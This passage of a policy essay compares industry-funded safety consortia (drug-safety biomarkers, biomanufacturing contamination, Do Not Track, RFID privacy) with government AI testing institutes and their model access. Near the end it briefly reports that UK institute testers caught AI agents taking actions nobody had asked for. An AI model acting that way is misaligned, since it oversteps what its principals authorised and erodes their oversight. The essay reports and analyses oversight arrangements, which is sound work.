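Peer reviewers at a journal could have asked for the same things, but the consortium could have taken its paper to another journal. In the terms of the forum-shopping model, the FDA was a strict certifier, and the companies had no more lenient one to choose.

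However, FDA was not a detached judge, because it helped fund PSTC and its laboratory supplied some of the KIM-1 data. The published review gives some protection against favouritism, since outsiders can read the objections and see how far the consortium met them.

The FDA sent the consortium its decision on 14 April (FDA, 2008), and the EMA reached similar conclusions that month. Both agencies "qualified" all seven markers, meaning they formally accepted them for a stated use. Companies could choose to add the markers to rat studies, alongside the existing blood tests and examination under the microscope.

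Both agencies declined to accept the markers for routine monitoring of people because the data didn't show well enough whether readings rose and fell as an injury developed and healed. A trial doctor would need to know that before using a marker to decide when to stop a drug. The agencies did allow companies to propose using the markers in particular trials.

The consortium could pool data and agree on a recommendation, but it couldn't promise any company that a regulator would accept the new tests. Sauer and colleagues call that promise "regulatory certainty". It also covers companies that never joined, unlike the American chipmakers' promise to give up certain solvents.

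### From rats to people

A second industry-backed group, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), won acceptance for markers of kidney damage in rats in 2010. Its researchers confirmed the location of the damage with tissue staining, according to EMA's *Qualification Opinion ILSI/HESI Submission of Novel Renal Biomarkers for Toxicity*. FDA's reviewers had listed the lack of such evidence as a weakness of PSTC's data.

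PSTC took another eight years to get a safety marker accepted for use in human trials. In October 2018 FDA qualified a combined score from six urine markers, the first safety marker it had qualified for use in people (BioCentury, *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker*, 2018). PSTC had worked on the score with a consortium run by the foundation that supports the US National Institutes of Health.

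Companies may use the score only in early trials with healthy volunteers, and only when they already have reason to fear kidney damage. They can use it to compare groups of volunteers on different doses, but it is not qualified for monitoring an individual.

The next success was a liver marker called GLDH. The usual liver tests measure enzymes that muscles also release, so they can mislead doctors when a patient has a muscle disease such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy. GLDH comes mainly from the liver. The consortium asked for European advice about it in December 2016, according to EMA's *Letter of support for glutamate dehydrogenase, a biomarker of hepatocellular liver injury* (2017). FDA received the full evidence in December 2023 and qualified the marker in November 2025, according to its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025).

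That one blood test took nine years. Progress can also look faster than it is, because regulators issue encouraging documents along the way. A "letter of support" means only that a marker deserves more study. Bioanalysis Zone's *FDA endorses urine biomarker panel for monitoring drug-related kidney injury risks* reports that in December 2024 FDA accepted a plan to study eight kidney markers in people. The consortium still had to submit the full evidence.

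PSTC does well on the track-record test because its rat studies led two regulators to change, in writing, what they accept. Members have shared data from more than 90 animal studies and more than ten human ones. HESI's own history, *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, describes its kidney markers as now routine throughout the industry. This evidence doesn't show how many volunteers avoided kidney damage, and a company that doesn't want to look for such damage can still leave the new markers out.

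### MIT's survey of contaminated drug factories

A non-profit runs PSTC, whose members did most of the testing in their own laboratories. MIT's Center for Biomedical Innovation is closer to a university lab brokering safety practice among rivals. It hosts the Consortium on Adventitious Agent Contamination in Biomanufacturing (CAACB), which has more than 20 member companies.

Many modern medicines are proteins that living cells produce in large tanks. If a virus gets into a tank, it can infect the cells and possibly reach patients. In the early 1980s, contaminated products made from human plasma gave HIV to many people with haemophilia. The newer cell-grown proteins have a much better record, and the MIT researchers knew of no case in which one had passed a virus to a patient.

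Contamination is rare enough that a single company learns little from its own experience. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Besides costing money to clean up, an incident can lower a company's share price, delay its new products and speed up approval of a competitor's drug.

The consortium collected the data confidentially, according to the conference abstract *Implications of the CAACB Virus Contamination in Biomanufacturing Project*. Its staff sent members a questionnaire with 166 questions about past contaminations and the precautions at their plants. The companies received the compiled results, according to the MIT Center for Biomedical Innovation's *Virus Contamination in Biomanufacturing* page, which lists a members-only white paper and a public article.

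The public article, *Viral contamination in biologic manufacture and implications for emerging therapies* (Barone, Wiebe and colleagues, 2020), includes survey answers from 20 companies. Nine of them reported at least one viral contamination since 1985, for a total of 18 contaminations involving nine viruses. Published reports had described only eight other cases, so the survey more than tripled the number known to outsiders.

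The source of the virus depended on the type of cell:

| | Hamster cells | Human or other primate cells |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminations | 12 | 6 |
| Different viruses | 4 | 5 |
| Viruses known to cause disease in people | 1 | 4 |
| Usual suspected source | Raw materials | Plant workers or the cells themselves |

Companies identified raw materials as the likely source in 11 cases, but they directly detected the virus in the suspect material in only three, and only after concentrating the sample or letting the virus multiply. The standard test of the finished cell culture takes two to four weeks, and it missed the virus in four of 14 contaminated batches.

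A faster genetic test (PCR) gives a result in less than a day but detects only the viruses it is designed for. In three cases, such a test detected the virus before it left the tank. In all six cases where contaminated fluid went on to the next stage of production, the company had no rapid test in place.

Members could therefore learn from one another that testing ingredients offers limited protection, that rapid tests limit the damage, and that staff can be a source of infection when the cells are human. Four companies have also begun heating the liquid that feeds the cells, to kill any virus before it reaches the tank, and none has had a contamination since. This is weak evidence, because at the survey's average rate four companies would together expect only about one contamination in ten years, and would have roughly a one in three chance of having none in that time by luck.

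The public article names the consortium's members but doesn't say which company had which contamination, such as the virus that got into one company's hamster cells through serum. Companies probably wouldn't have answered without this anonymity. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company left out its most embarrassing case, and patients from finding out which plants had trouble. The secrecy would be harder to defend if contaminated medicine had reached patients, but the companies reported that they had destroyed all the drug substance from contaminated cultures.

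The lab had no firewall between its funders and its research. Members paid for the work, and 26 of the article's 34 authors worked for member companies at the time. Barone and colleagues disclose this clearly and say they aimed to help the industry produce safe and effective products. Company engineers know how a plant works, so their help probably improved the study. But they were also helping to interpret evidence about their own employers' precautions, which Barone and colleagues judged largely effective.

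Some of the findings were still unwelcome. The researchers found that 45% of companies had had a contamination, a higher share than they had expected. One contamination disrupted supply so badly that some patients couldn't get enough of their drug for a time. Because the results were anonymous, though, no member had to fear losing customers to another. The survey showed that rivals would share bad news with each other, but it was a much weaker test of whether the lab could publish bad news about a named member.

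The survey's effect on practice is also less clear than PSTC's. The article warns makers of cell therapies, whose products are living cells, that they can't use the methods that remove viruses from ordinary protein drugs. MIT News suggested that the findings could help such companies write safety guidelines. Neither source traces a finished guideline or regulation to the survey. Some members had already adopted rapid tests and heat treatment before answering the survey, so it can't have caused those changes.

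### Public money and industry priorities in Europe

IMI was a partnership between the European Commission and EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association. It ran in two phases from 2008 to 2020, and the second was worth more than €3 billion, according to Moran (2019), in *EU's new IHI program aims to 'push the boundaries'*. One of its official purposes was to address market failures, where society needs research that companies have too little reason to pay for.

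The Commission nevertheless asked EFPIA to identify the main barriers to innovation, and the resulting research agenda became the basis of IMI. This history comes from *More private than public* (2020), a highly critical report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. When the group asked IMI's executive director what counted as precompetitive research, the director said nobody could define it because it changes over time. The group concluded that the term means whatever companies agree to work on together. That is probably true of most consortia, but here the companies' agreement also limited what public money paid for.

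To see what the agenda left out, Corporate Europe Observatory searched IMI's project descriptions for 25 research priorities that the World Health Organization (WHO) listed in 2013. It found no projects on hearing loss, illnesses in newborns or severe bleeding after childbirth, and only one result for malaria, a phone app for reporting side effects of medicines.

The search exaggerates some of the gaps. For example, it counts no projects on ischaemic heart disease but notes three on cardiovascular disease. Another EU programme may also have funded topics missing from IMI. Still, WHO had observed in 2013 that industry-driven programmes such as IMI had not yet addressed neglected tropical diseases. The pattern is more direct evidence than the general studies of industry and research agendas, because the projects can be compared with a public body's published list of needs.

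EFPIA also wrote that some IMI projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". It meant this as a benefit, since sharing the work saved money, but the statement weakened the case for public money. Critics of SEMATECH's subsidy made a similar point.

The sharpest dispute was about preparing for epidemics. In 2017 the Commission's representatives proposed that IMI fund work to speed up vaccines for viruses before an outbreak began. The drug companies blocked the idea, according to a Guardian report that Business Insider (2020) summarised a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic.

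IMI denied that it had neglected coronaviruses in favour of other diseases, and pointed to its investments in vaccines and its response to Ebola. EFPIA called Corporate Europe Observatory's report a "biased, misrepresentation" and listed IMI's achievements, including 69 new drug targets. The campaigners changed the subtitle of their Ebola section after exchanging letters with IMI.

The reply about Ebola has some force, because that work also addressed a dangerous infectious disease with few paying customers. But neither it nor a list of drug targets explains why the companies turned down the 2017 proposal. In May 2020, eight COVID-19 projects shared $127 million under IMI (Sheridan, 2020, *Eight COVID-19 projects share $127M under Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative*). That was a quick response to an outbreak, whereas the Commission had wanted to prepare for one. Nobody can tell whether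 the rejected work would have helped against COVID-19, since vaccine research begun in 2017 might have focused on the wrong viruses.

Evaluations have not settled whether IMI was worth the money. Corporate Europe Observatory interprets the official evaluations as showing little impact on patients and no concrete evidence of economic benefits. New medicines can take well over a decade to reach patients, so an early evaluation would find few benefits even if the research was excellent. The European Commission also ordered the final assessment of the second phase, *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)*, which covers IMI's successor as well. Outside evaluators can do honest work under this arrangement, but it let one of the two partners choose who judged the partnership.

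IMI did support useful safety research. Its SAFE-T project worked with PSTC on markers of kidney, liver and blood vessel damage, and regulators issued letters of support for some of these markers. The companies were willing to cooperate on safety tests in the same programme where they turned down work on epidemic preparedness.

### Why safety testing suits cooperation

A better kidney test helps all drug companies without giving any of them an advantage in selling a particular drug. In the drug trials in the Cochrane review, by contrast, a sponsor gained when its own product looked good. A company gains little from a kidney test that misses damage, since the damage may appear later in a larger, more expensive trial. A test that gives false alarms also hurts companies, because it can lead them to abandon safe drugs.

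Sauer and colleagues add that regulators also gain from better tests. When a regulator approves a drug, the company collects the profits while the regulator takes on the risk to public health, but when a regulator accepts a better test, both can more easily tell safe drugs from harmful ones. Patients usually benefit too, but a company may also use a reassuring marker to justify giving volunteers higher doses. If the marker is wrong, the volunteers suffer, which is a good reason for regulators to permit only narrow uses at first.

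The work also had a measurable outcome, because pathologists can examine a kidney and compare what they see with the marker. The regrading exercise showed that this standard was less objective than it sounds, but the reviewers could measure the disagreement and calculate how much it mattered. Success is much harder to define for a programme preparing for an epidemic that may never come.

Finally, a regulator was waiting for the result. It had told the companies what evidence it wanted, and they knew that good data would lead to a decision they could use. HESI describes a similar case in heart safety, where its published animal studies supported an international guideline on testing drugs for a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. HESI says approved drugs have rarely caused the problem unexpectedly since then, but it is assessing its own work, and closer heart monitoring in human trials may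 also have helped.

The MIT survey had the first two advantages, but no regulator had committed to using its results, which may be why its influence is harder to trace. The 2017 epidemic proposal had few of these advantages. Most of the benefit would have gone to the public, and although a regulator can accept a test, it can't supply paying customers for a vaccine before an outbreak.

These favourable conditions also limit what we can conclude from the successes. PSTC's members cooperated on how to measure harm, but the consortium never had to announce that a member's best-selling drug was causing it. A lab that begins with shared measurements will recruit competing companies more easily, but it will need separate funding that members can't block to study the questions those measurements raise about their products.

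Working closely with a regulator also risks giving companies a chance to lobby it. Corporate Europe Observatory makes this objection to IMI projects, and notes that EFPIA had complained of regulators becoming more "risk-averse". PSTC had just as much contact with regulators, but in its case FDA published a detailed account of what the companies asked for, what its reviewers objected to and what they finally allowed.

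## Case record in internet companies: university hosts for privacy and online safety norms

The drug companies in PSTC knew what evidence regulators wanted and knew that good data would lead to a decision. Internet companies and privacy advocates tried to agree on limits to online tracking at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web. But nobody with legal power had promised to adopt the result, and any company could ignore it.

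MIT hosted W3C from 1994 to the end of 2022, and institutions in Europe and Asia later joined it as hosts, according to MIT News' *World Wide Web Consortium is now a public-interest nonprofit organization*. W3C was not a legal entity, so the host universities paid its staff and collected members' fees. AdExchanger's *The W3C Is At A Crossroads For The Web And Itself* describes MIT as W3C's main financial safety net. W3C is much bigger than a typical consortium-funded lab and mainly produces standards rather than research, but it had the same basic arrangement, with a university host and competing companies that paid to belong.

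### The Do Not Track talks

Advertising companies track people from site to site, often with cookies, small files that can give each browser a unique number. In 2007 ten consumer groups asked for a national do-not-track list like the US do-not-call list for telephone sales. Browser makers later chose a simpler method, a setting that adds the line "DNT: 1" to the browser's requests to websites. This means the user prefers not to be tracked, but it doesn't block tracking, so it works only if the site complies.

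W3C's working group first met in September 2011. It had to decide how browsers should send the signal and, a much harder question, what a site should do on receiving it.

For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (2014), Tene and Hughes interviewed six people about the talks, including two officials who had worked on similar negotiations elsewhere. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, while smaller companies and large non-profits paid $7,900. The chairs could admit invited experts for free. By March 2014 the group had seven invited experts and 99 other participants from 42 organisations.

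Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and invited expert, told Tene and Hughes that advertising organisations had sent as many people as they could to make it hard for the group to agree on anything the advertisers disliked. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), the industry's self-regulatory organisation, did attend, as did its member associations and several of their members. Some industry participants complained instead that the fees and travel kept small companies out and left large multinationals in charge.

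W3C's rules called for consensus, with majority votes as a last resort, but they didn't specify how much agreement counted as consensus. After 105 conference calls, the group still had no settled definition of "tracking".

The main dispute was whether the signal meant "do not target" or "do not collect". Advertising companies were willing to stop showing targeted adverts to people who sent it, but they wanted to keep gathering data about them. Privacy advocates thought the signal's entire purpose was to stop the data collection.

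W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), by the group's co-chairs, describes a proposed compromise. Mozilla, Stanford researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested replacing unique numbers with cookies that only placed a browser in a group of at least 1,024 similar users. Advertisers could reach people interested in cars without being able to follow any one of them. Industry representatives liked the idea of targeting groups but wanted to keep using unique numbers to sort people into them.

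The two sides also disagreed about facts. Industry representatives said companies needed to keep detailed browsing records for up to seven years for accounting, and for one year to prove that adverts had appeared. W3C invited accountants from Deloitte to explain the accounting requirement. The head of the body behind the one-year requirement told the group that it had waived the rule when companies asked on privacy grounds. This was useful work for a convener, but the group still couldn't agree on how long companies needed to keep the records.

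### How the price of agreement rose

In February 2012 the DAA had seemed ready to accept the signal. It promised to add browser signals to its own opt-out tools and expected to finish within nine months. In May Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. The group agreed in June that browsers should not do this, but Microsoft confirmed its plan in August. All six of Tene and Hughes's interviewees considered the decision disastrous for the talks.

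By July 2013, 20% to 25% of users were sending the signal, according to Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association. He expected the share to approach 50% soon. He told the group that the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable".

Suppose a site earns half as much from an advert when it can't track the user. If 5% of users opt out, the site loses 2.5% of its advertising revenue, but if 50% do, it loses 25%. The norm would cost the site ten times as much without any change in its wording.

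The industry also reasonably objected that default signals don't show what a user wants. Antivirus software and internet routers could add the signal too, and nobody had a reliable way to tell these cases from a deliberate choice. But by mid-2013 the DAA had mostly stopped trying to solve that problem. It offered weaker limits, assuming that many users would send the signal.

The US carmakers accused of delaying smog controls had agreed not to get ahead of one another. Microsoft moved ahead of its rivals on privacy, which damaged the talks. A convener that relies on consensus may find it easier to keep every company in the talks if none moves first, which is an awkward incentive for a body that wants higher standards.

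### Rejecting the industry's proposal

In July 2013 the co-chairs rejected the DAA's proposal as the basis for further work, chose a draft that one of them had prepared with W3C staff, and recorded this as a decision of the group. When Alan Chapell questioned this on the group's mailing list, Roessler (2013), a W3C staff member, answered that the chairs' job was to find the option with the weakest objections. Wiley (2013), who represented Yahoo, replied that the industry's version had the fewest objections, because industry participants had opposed only the chairs' draft while advocates had opposed both. If Mayer was right that advertising groups had packed the meetings, counting objections would have rewarded them for it.

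The decision is good evidence that W3C was independent, since its members included companies that backed the rejected proposal. But W3C could not make those companies follow the alternative. The DAA left in September, arguing that W3C was suited to technical questions but not to public policy. AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits 'Do Not Track' Group* reported that several of the DAA's member associations stayed.

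Some privacy advocates had also lost patience with the process. Mayer had resigned in July, and Jeff Chester called it "a farce". In an October poll, 22 of 43 respondents wanted to continue and 17 wanted to stop, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Tim Berners-Lee To Decide Fate Of W3C Privacy Group*. However, 26 opposed the leaders' plan for continuing.

W3C kept the group open until 17 January 2019, when Jia (2019) announced that it had closed because adoption had not progressed. The final document, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), explains how to send the signal but leaves others to define what a site must do in response. An earlier draft had blamed W3C's members for not implementing the standard, but Seltzer (2018), W3C's strategy lead, pointed out that websites and browser makers outside W3C had not adopted it either.

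Consumer Watchdog reported in 2013 that most publishers and advertising networks ignored the signal. Neither its account nor W3C's closing notice gives a figure for how many sites honoured it, so the extent of the failure is unclear.

W3C had failed in a similar way before. In 2002 it published P3P, a standard that let browsers read websites' privacy policies automatically. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of sites posted bogus policies to get around the browser's cookie blocking.

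### A similar signal with a law behind it

Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist at Wesleyan University, co-founded a successor called Global Privacy Control in 2020. Like its predecessor, it adds a line to the browser's requests, but California law treats that line as a legal demand to stop selling or sharing the user's personal data. Businesses must comply within 15 business days.

By August 2026 at least 12 states required businesses to honour such signals, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026). In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora settled a case involving the signal, and the farm-supplies chain Tractor Supply later paid $1.35 million in another. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer the setting. *Intent to Prototype*, the proposal to build the setting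 into Google's Chrome, cites this law as one reason.

W3C is now working on a specification for this signal. W3C's *WG New Spec* cites research in which switching the signal on reduced what the researchers call "intractable" cookies by 30% on average. This is better evidence of an effect than anything W3C published when it closed the Do Not Track group.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the new signal restricts companies less. They can still collect data for their own use, which many advocates in the earlier talks would have rejected. The law also supplied definitions that the working group had failed to agree on, so enforcement alone doesn't explain the difference. Some companies still ignore the signal. In September 2025, officials in California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation of businesses they suspected of doing so.

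### Radio tags and plans for the public

Companies sponsored MIT's Auto-ID Center, which developed radio tags that could give each product its own number, so that shops could track goods without scanning bar codes. The software company SAP paid for some of the early research, according to Cover Pages, a reference site on data standards. The technical work was successful enough to become the basis of a non-profit standards body, EPCglobal, in November 2003.

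The centre handled public concerns less well. In July 2003 CASPIAN, a group opposed to tracking shoppers, searched the centre's website for the word "confidential" and found documents written for its sponsors. In one, a public relations firm recommended a plan that "neutralizes opposition and mitigates possible public backlash", according to EDRi's *RFID developers aim to neutralise opposition* (2003). The firm also suggested creating an international privacy council.

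According to CASPIAN's press release, reproduced in the mailing-list message *Re: public relations hole in RFID web site*, the documents discussed how to "pacify" worried citizens and considered renaming the devices "green tags". They also included a survey in which 78% of consumers thought the tags were bad for privacy and 61% worried about their health.

Roberti (2003) defended the centre in a trade magazine article, *Do the Right Thing*. He accused CASPIAN of invading the sponsors' privacy and argued that the documents were either already public or due to be. His defence answers the charge of secrecy but not the objection to the plan itself. A convener isn't neutral between industry and the public if it is planning how to neutralise one side. The documents don't show that the centre followed all of the firm's advice, or that anyone altered the engineering research.

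The privacy council is a warning about safeguards. In one of the experiments on trust, an independent advisory board made an industry partnership seem fairer. A lab could set up a board mainly to seem fairer, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so without seeing whether the board could change anything.

Sponsors and their customers also had reasons to protect privacy. Wal-Mart proposed adding a "kill" command to the centre's specification so that a tag could be disabled, according to eWeek's *Benetton on RFID and Privacy Worries*. Shops would probably lose little by disabling tags at the till, since they mostly need them before a customer pays. But the command would protect customers only if shops used it. Campaigners kept up the pressure, and in November 2003 CASPIAN and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse issued the *Position Statement on the Use of RFID on Consumer Products*.

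### The Digital Wellness Lab and its pledge

The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School, studies how technology affects young people. When it opened in March 2021, its supporters included Facebook, Instagram, Roblox and Walt Disney Television, according to Age of Learning (2021), an education company that also supported it. These ties were public from the start, unlike many industry ties in social media research.

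The lab's founder, the paediatrician Michael Rich, promised "unbiased, scientific research" that would allow people to "synergize rather than criticize", according to BioSpace's *Boston Children's Hospital Launches Digital Wellness Lab as Global Resource*. This approach is reasonable because companies control the design of their products and may listen more readily to a partner than to a critic. But a safety lab sometimes has to criticise, and Rich's remark at the launch did not set a policy on what the lab could publish.

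In June 2023 the lab introduced the Inspired Internet Pledge, which it created "in collaboration with Pinterest" (Pinterest, *The Inspired Internet Pledge*, 2023). Companies that sign it commit to making the internet safer and healthier, especially for young people. The lab announced the first signatories that December in *Announcing Early Signatories to the Inspired Internet Pledge* (2023).

Pinterest therefore helped write a norm that it then publicly supported. In February 2025, Aura (2025), which sells online safety services to families, announced that it would sign the pledge and donate to the hospital and its lab, and that its chief executive would join the hospital's trust board. None of this is improper, and Aura may well support the pledge's aims, but the lab is in an awkward position if it accepts a company's money and also has to judge whether the company is keeping its promise.

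The pledge's aim is also too broad to check easily. The carmakers' promise on automatic braking named a feature and a date, so anyone could count the cars that had it. The pledge's list of signatories shows only who has signed, so to measure what the pledge changed, researchers would have to compare companies' products before and after signing, ideally alongside those of companies that didn't sign.

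### Research for a forum of rival platforms

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to stop terrorists from using their services. Its academic research arm is the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), based at King's College London. GNET's *What We Do* page describes GIFCT as "independent but industry-funded".

GIFCT has changed academic hosts once. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, led the first research network, which produced 13 papers, according to GIFCT's *Global Research Network on Terrorism and Technology*. King's was leading the successor network by April 2020, when Tech Against Terrorism (2020) joined partners including George Washington University. Nothing indicates that GIFCT moved the work because it disliked the findings.

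GNET calls itself the forum's "research arm", which makes it sound more like part of the organisation that funds it than a neutral host. But it doesn't study only what extremists do. One of its reports covers how platforms respond to online groups that celebrate violence, a subject that could make its funders look bad.

A group that studies extremism in video games joined the network in May 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). After one conference, GNET cited a record 739 registrations as evidence that its work was highly valuable to people in the field. Registrations show interest, but GNET would pass the track-record test only if a platform had changed a moderation rule or detection tool because of one of its papers.

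### Costly and cheap norms

| Norm | Likely cost to companies | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | Advertising revenue, rising with the number of users who opt out | Too little use for W3C to continue |
| Kill command for radio tags | Probably small | A proposal for the specification, not use in shops |
| Inspired Internet Pledge | Depends on what each company decides to do | Signatures |
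| GNET's research findings | Nothing unless a platform acts on them | Papers and conference registrations |

Companies fought hardest over the norm that most clearly burdened them. The evidence for the less demanding norms consists mostly of activity and promises, so it doesn't show that they succeeded. A company may have signed the pledge because signing was easy, because the pledge required little change, or because the company agreed with it.

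The Do Not Track talks provide better evidence that cost mattered. The advertising industry offered to treat the signal as an opt-out when few people used it, and withdrew the offer when many did. Microsoft's decision also destroyed trust, so cost may not be the only explanation, but Zaneis himself linked the change to the number of users.

Carmakers kept their promise to install automatic brakes despite the cost, so cost alone doesn't make a voluntary norm fail. One difference is that every carmaker had to add similar equipment, while limits on tracking would have hurt some internet companies much more than others. An advertising network that follows people across other companies' sites depends on tracking more than a company with a large site of its own does. Some industry participants told Tene and Hughes that they worried less about privacy advocates than about rivals using the standard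 to gain an advantage.

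## AI safety institutes run by governments with company partners

The Do Not Track talks failed partly because no government had promised to enforce the result. AI safety institutes are part of government. Britain's AI Security Institute says it is a directorate of the science department, and its American counterpart is a unit of the Commerce Department. Researchers at both test AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them.

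Taxpayers pay the testers, so a company can't punish an unwelcome result by cancelling its membership. But the companies own the models and both institutes test them by voluntary agreement, so a company that dislikes a result can decline the next test.

Losing access can do more damage than losing money. A consortium-funded lab that loses one of its 20 members can recruit another whose money is just as good. But if one of five leading developers stops sharing its models with an institute, the institute can learn very little about what that developer is building from its access to the other four.

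### The American consortium and its changing instructions

The United States set up a convener as well as a testing body, the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support the institute, which was new and part of NIST. According to NIST, members would help develop guidelines on risk management, security and measuring what models can do. They would also work on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it.

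AISIC's membership was much broader than a typical consortium-funded lab's. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* includes statements from Amazon, Adobe and other companies, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon universities, California's technology department, and METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. Most are polite and general, but a few members wanted something specific. Adobe, for instance, looked forward to work on tools for authenticating digital content.

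A mixed membership makes it harder for one industry to control the agenda, but the host can still change it. In March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement. NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also removed the work on authenticating content that Adobe had looked forward to.

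The consortium's original tasks came from an executive order by President Biden, so his successor could replace them even without a complaint from any company.

It is hard to find a safety practice that changed because of the consortium. The institute published draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. It also took public comments, so outsiders can't easily tell what consortium members contributed. Since then, the government's work with AI developers seems to have moved to agreements with individual companies, and it is unclear how active the consortium still is.

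### A testing centre that stopped publishing

The institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

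The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the government can assess models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model could do if someone got past its protections. Some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

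This is much deeper access than a company is likely to give a university lab whose members include its rivals. But the Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and best practices, so the office that looks for faults in companies' models also has to keep those companies willing to cooperate.

The public sees little of the results. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). It had a newly appointed director six months earlier.

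The White House has also taken more direct control. By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

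There is a reasonable case for some of this. A model that can break into computer systems is a national security problem, and a detailed public account of its abilities could help attackers. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. But people who work for the president may be reluctant to publish bad news about American companies that he wants to succeed, and without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether that is happening.

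The White House has not released its testing rules either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It finalised the rules, a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

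On present evidence, the American centre fails the independence test. The government, not the companies, reportedly stopped it from publishing. The Health Effects Institute faced a similar risk from the Environmental Protection Agency, but it had other funders and its own board.

### How Britain lost access for a month

The British institute is much better funded. It has £360 million in government money, while the American centre will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British figure may cover more than one year, so the annual gap may be smaller than it looks. The institute has also attracted leading technical staff while paying less than private companies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), a largely admiring commentary.

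In spring 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, whereas National Science Foundation centres typically let members delay a paper by up to 90 days. The institute's testers have also caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for, a result the developers would probably not have chosen to publicise.

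In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

The explanation, which came out two weeks later, was that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models. Cairncross, who runs that office, was one of the two officials invited to help manage the American testing centre.

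On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the first reports of the request and of the reversal. But Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the institute went without that model for at least a month and could no longer test it before release.

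Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic was trying to avoid a bad result. The company appears to have complied with a request from its own government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models, and that giving it this power would take legislation. Even a British law might not be enough, because a company can't easily obey two governments with conflicting demands. According to Stan, Bloomberg reported that the US government had earlier in the year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

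Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

### If a company refuses

If a company declines a test, an institute can still examine the product after release, as a paying customer could, though the safeguards would then be in place. This would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to selected US organisations.

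It can also test open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download them. In one such study, the AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open models could therefore give a rough idea of what a withheld model can do, but the warning would come months late.

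Similarly, a company may not need a contractual veto over publication if the institute knows that the company could refuse the next test. NIST's description of the American agreements covers testing, information-sharing and classified work, but includes no commitment to publish. A sensible agreement would settle the publication terms before testing starts, because the company has a strong reason to bargain once there is a damaging result.

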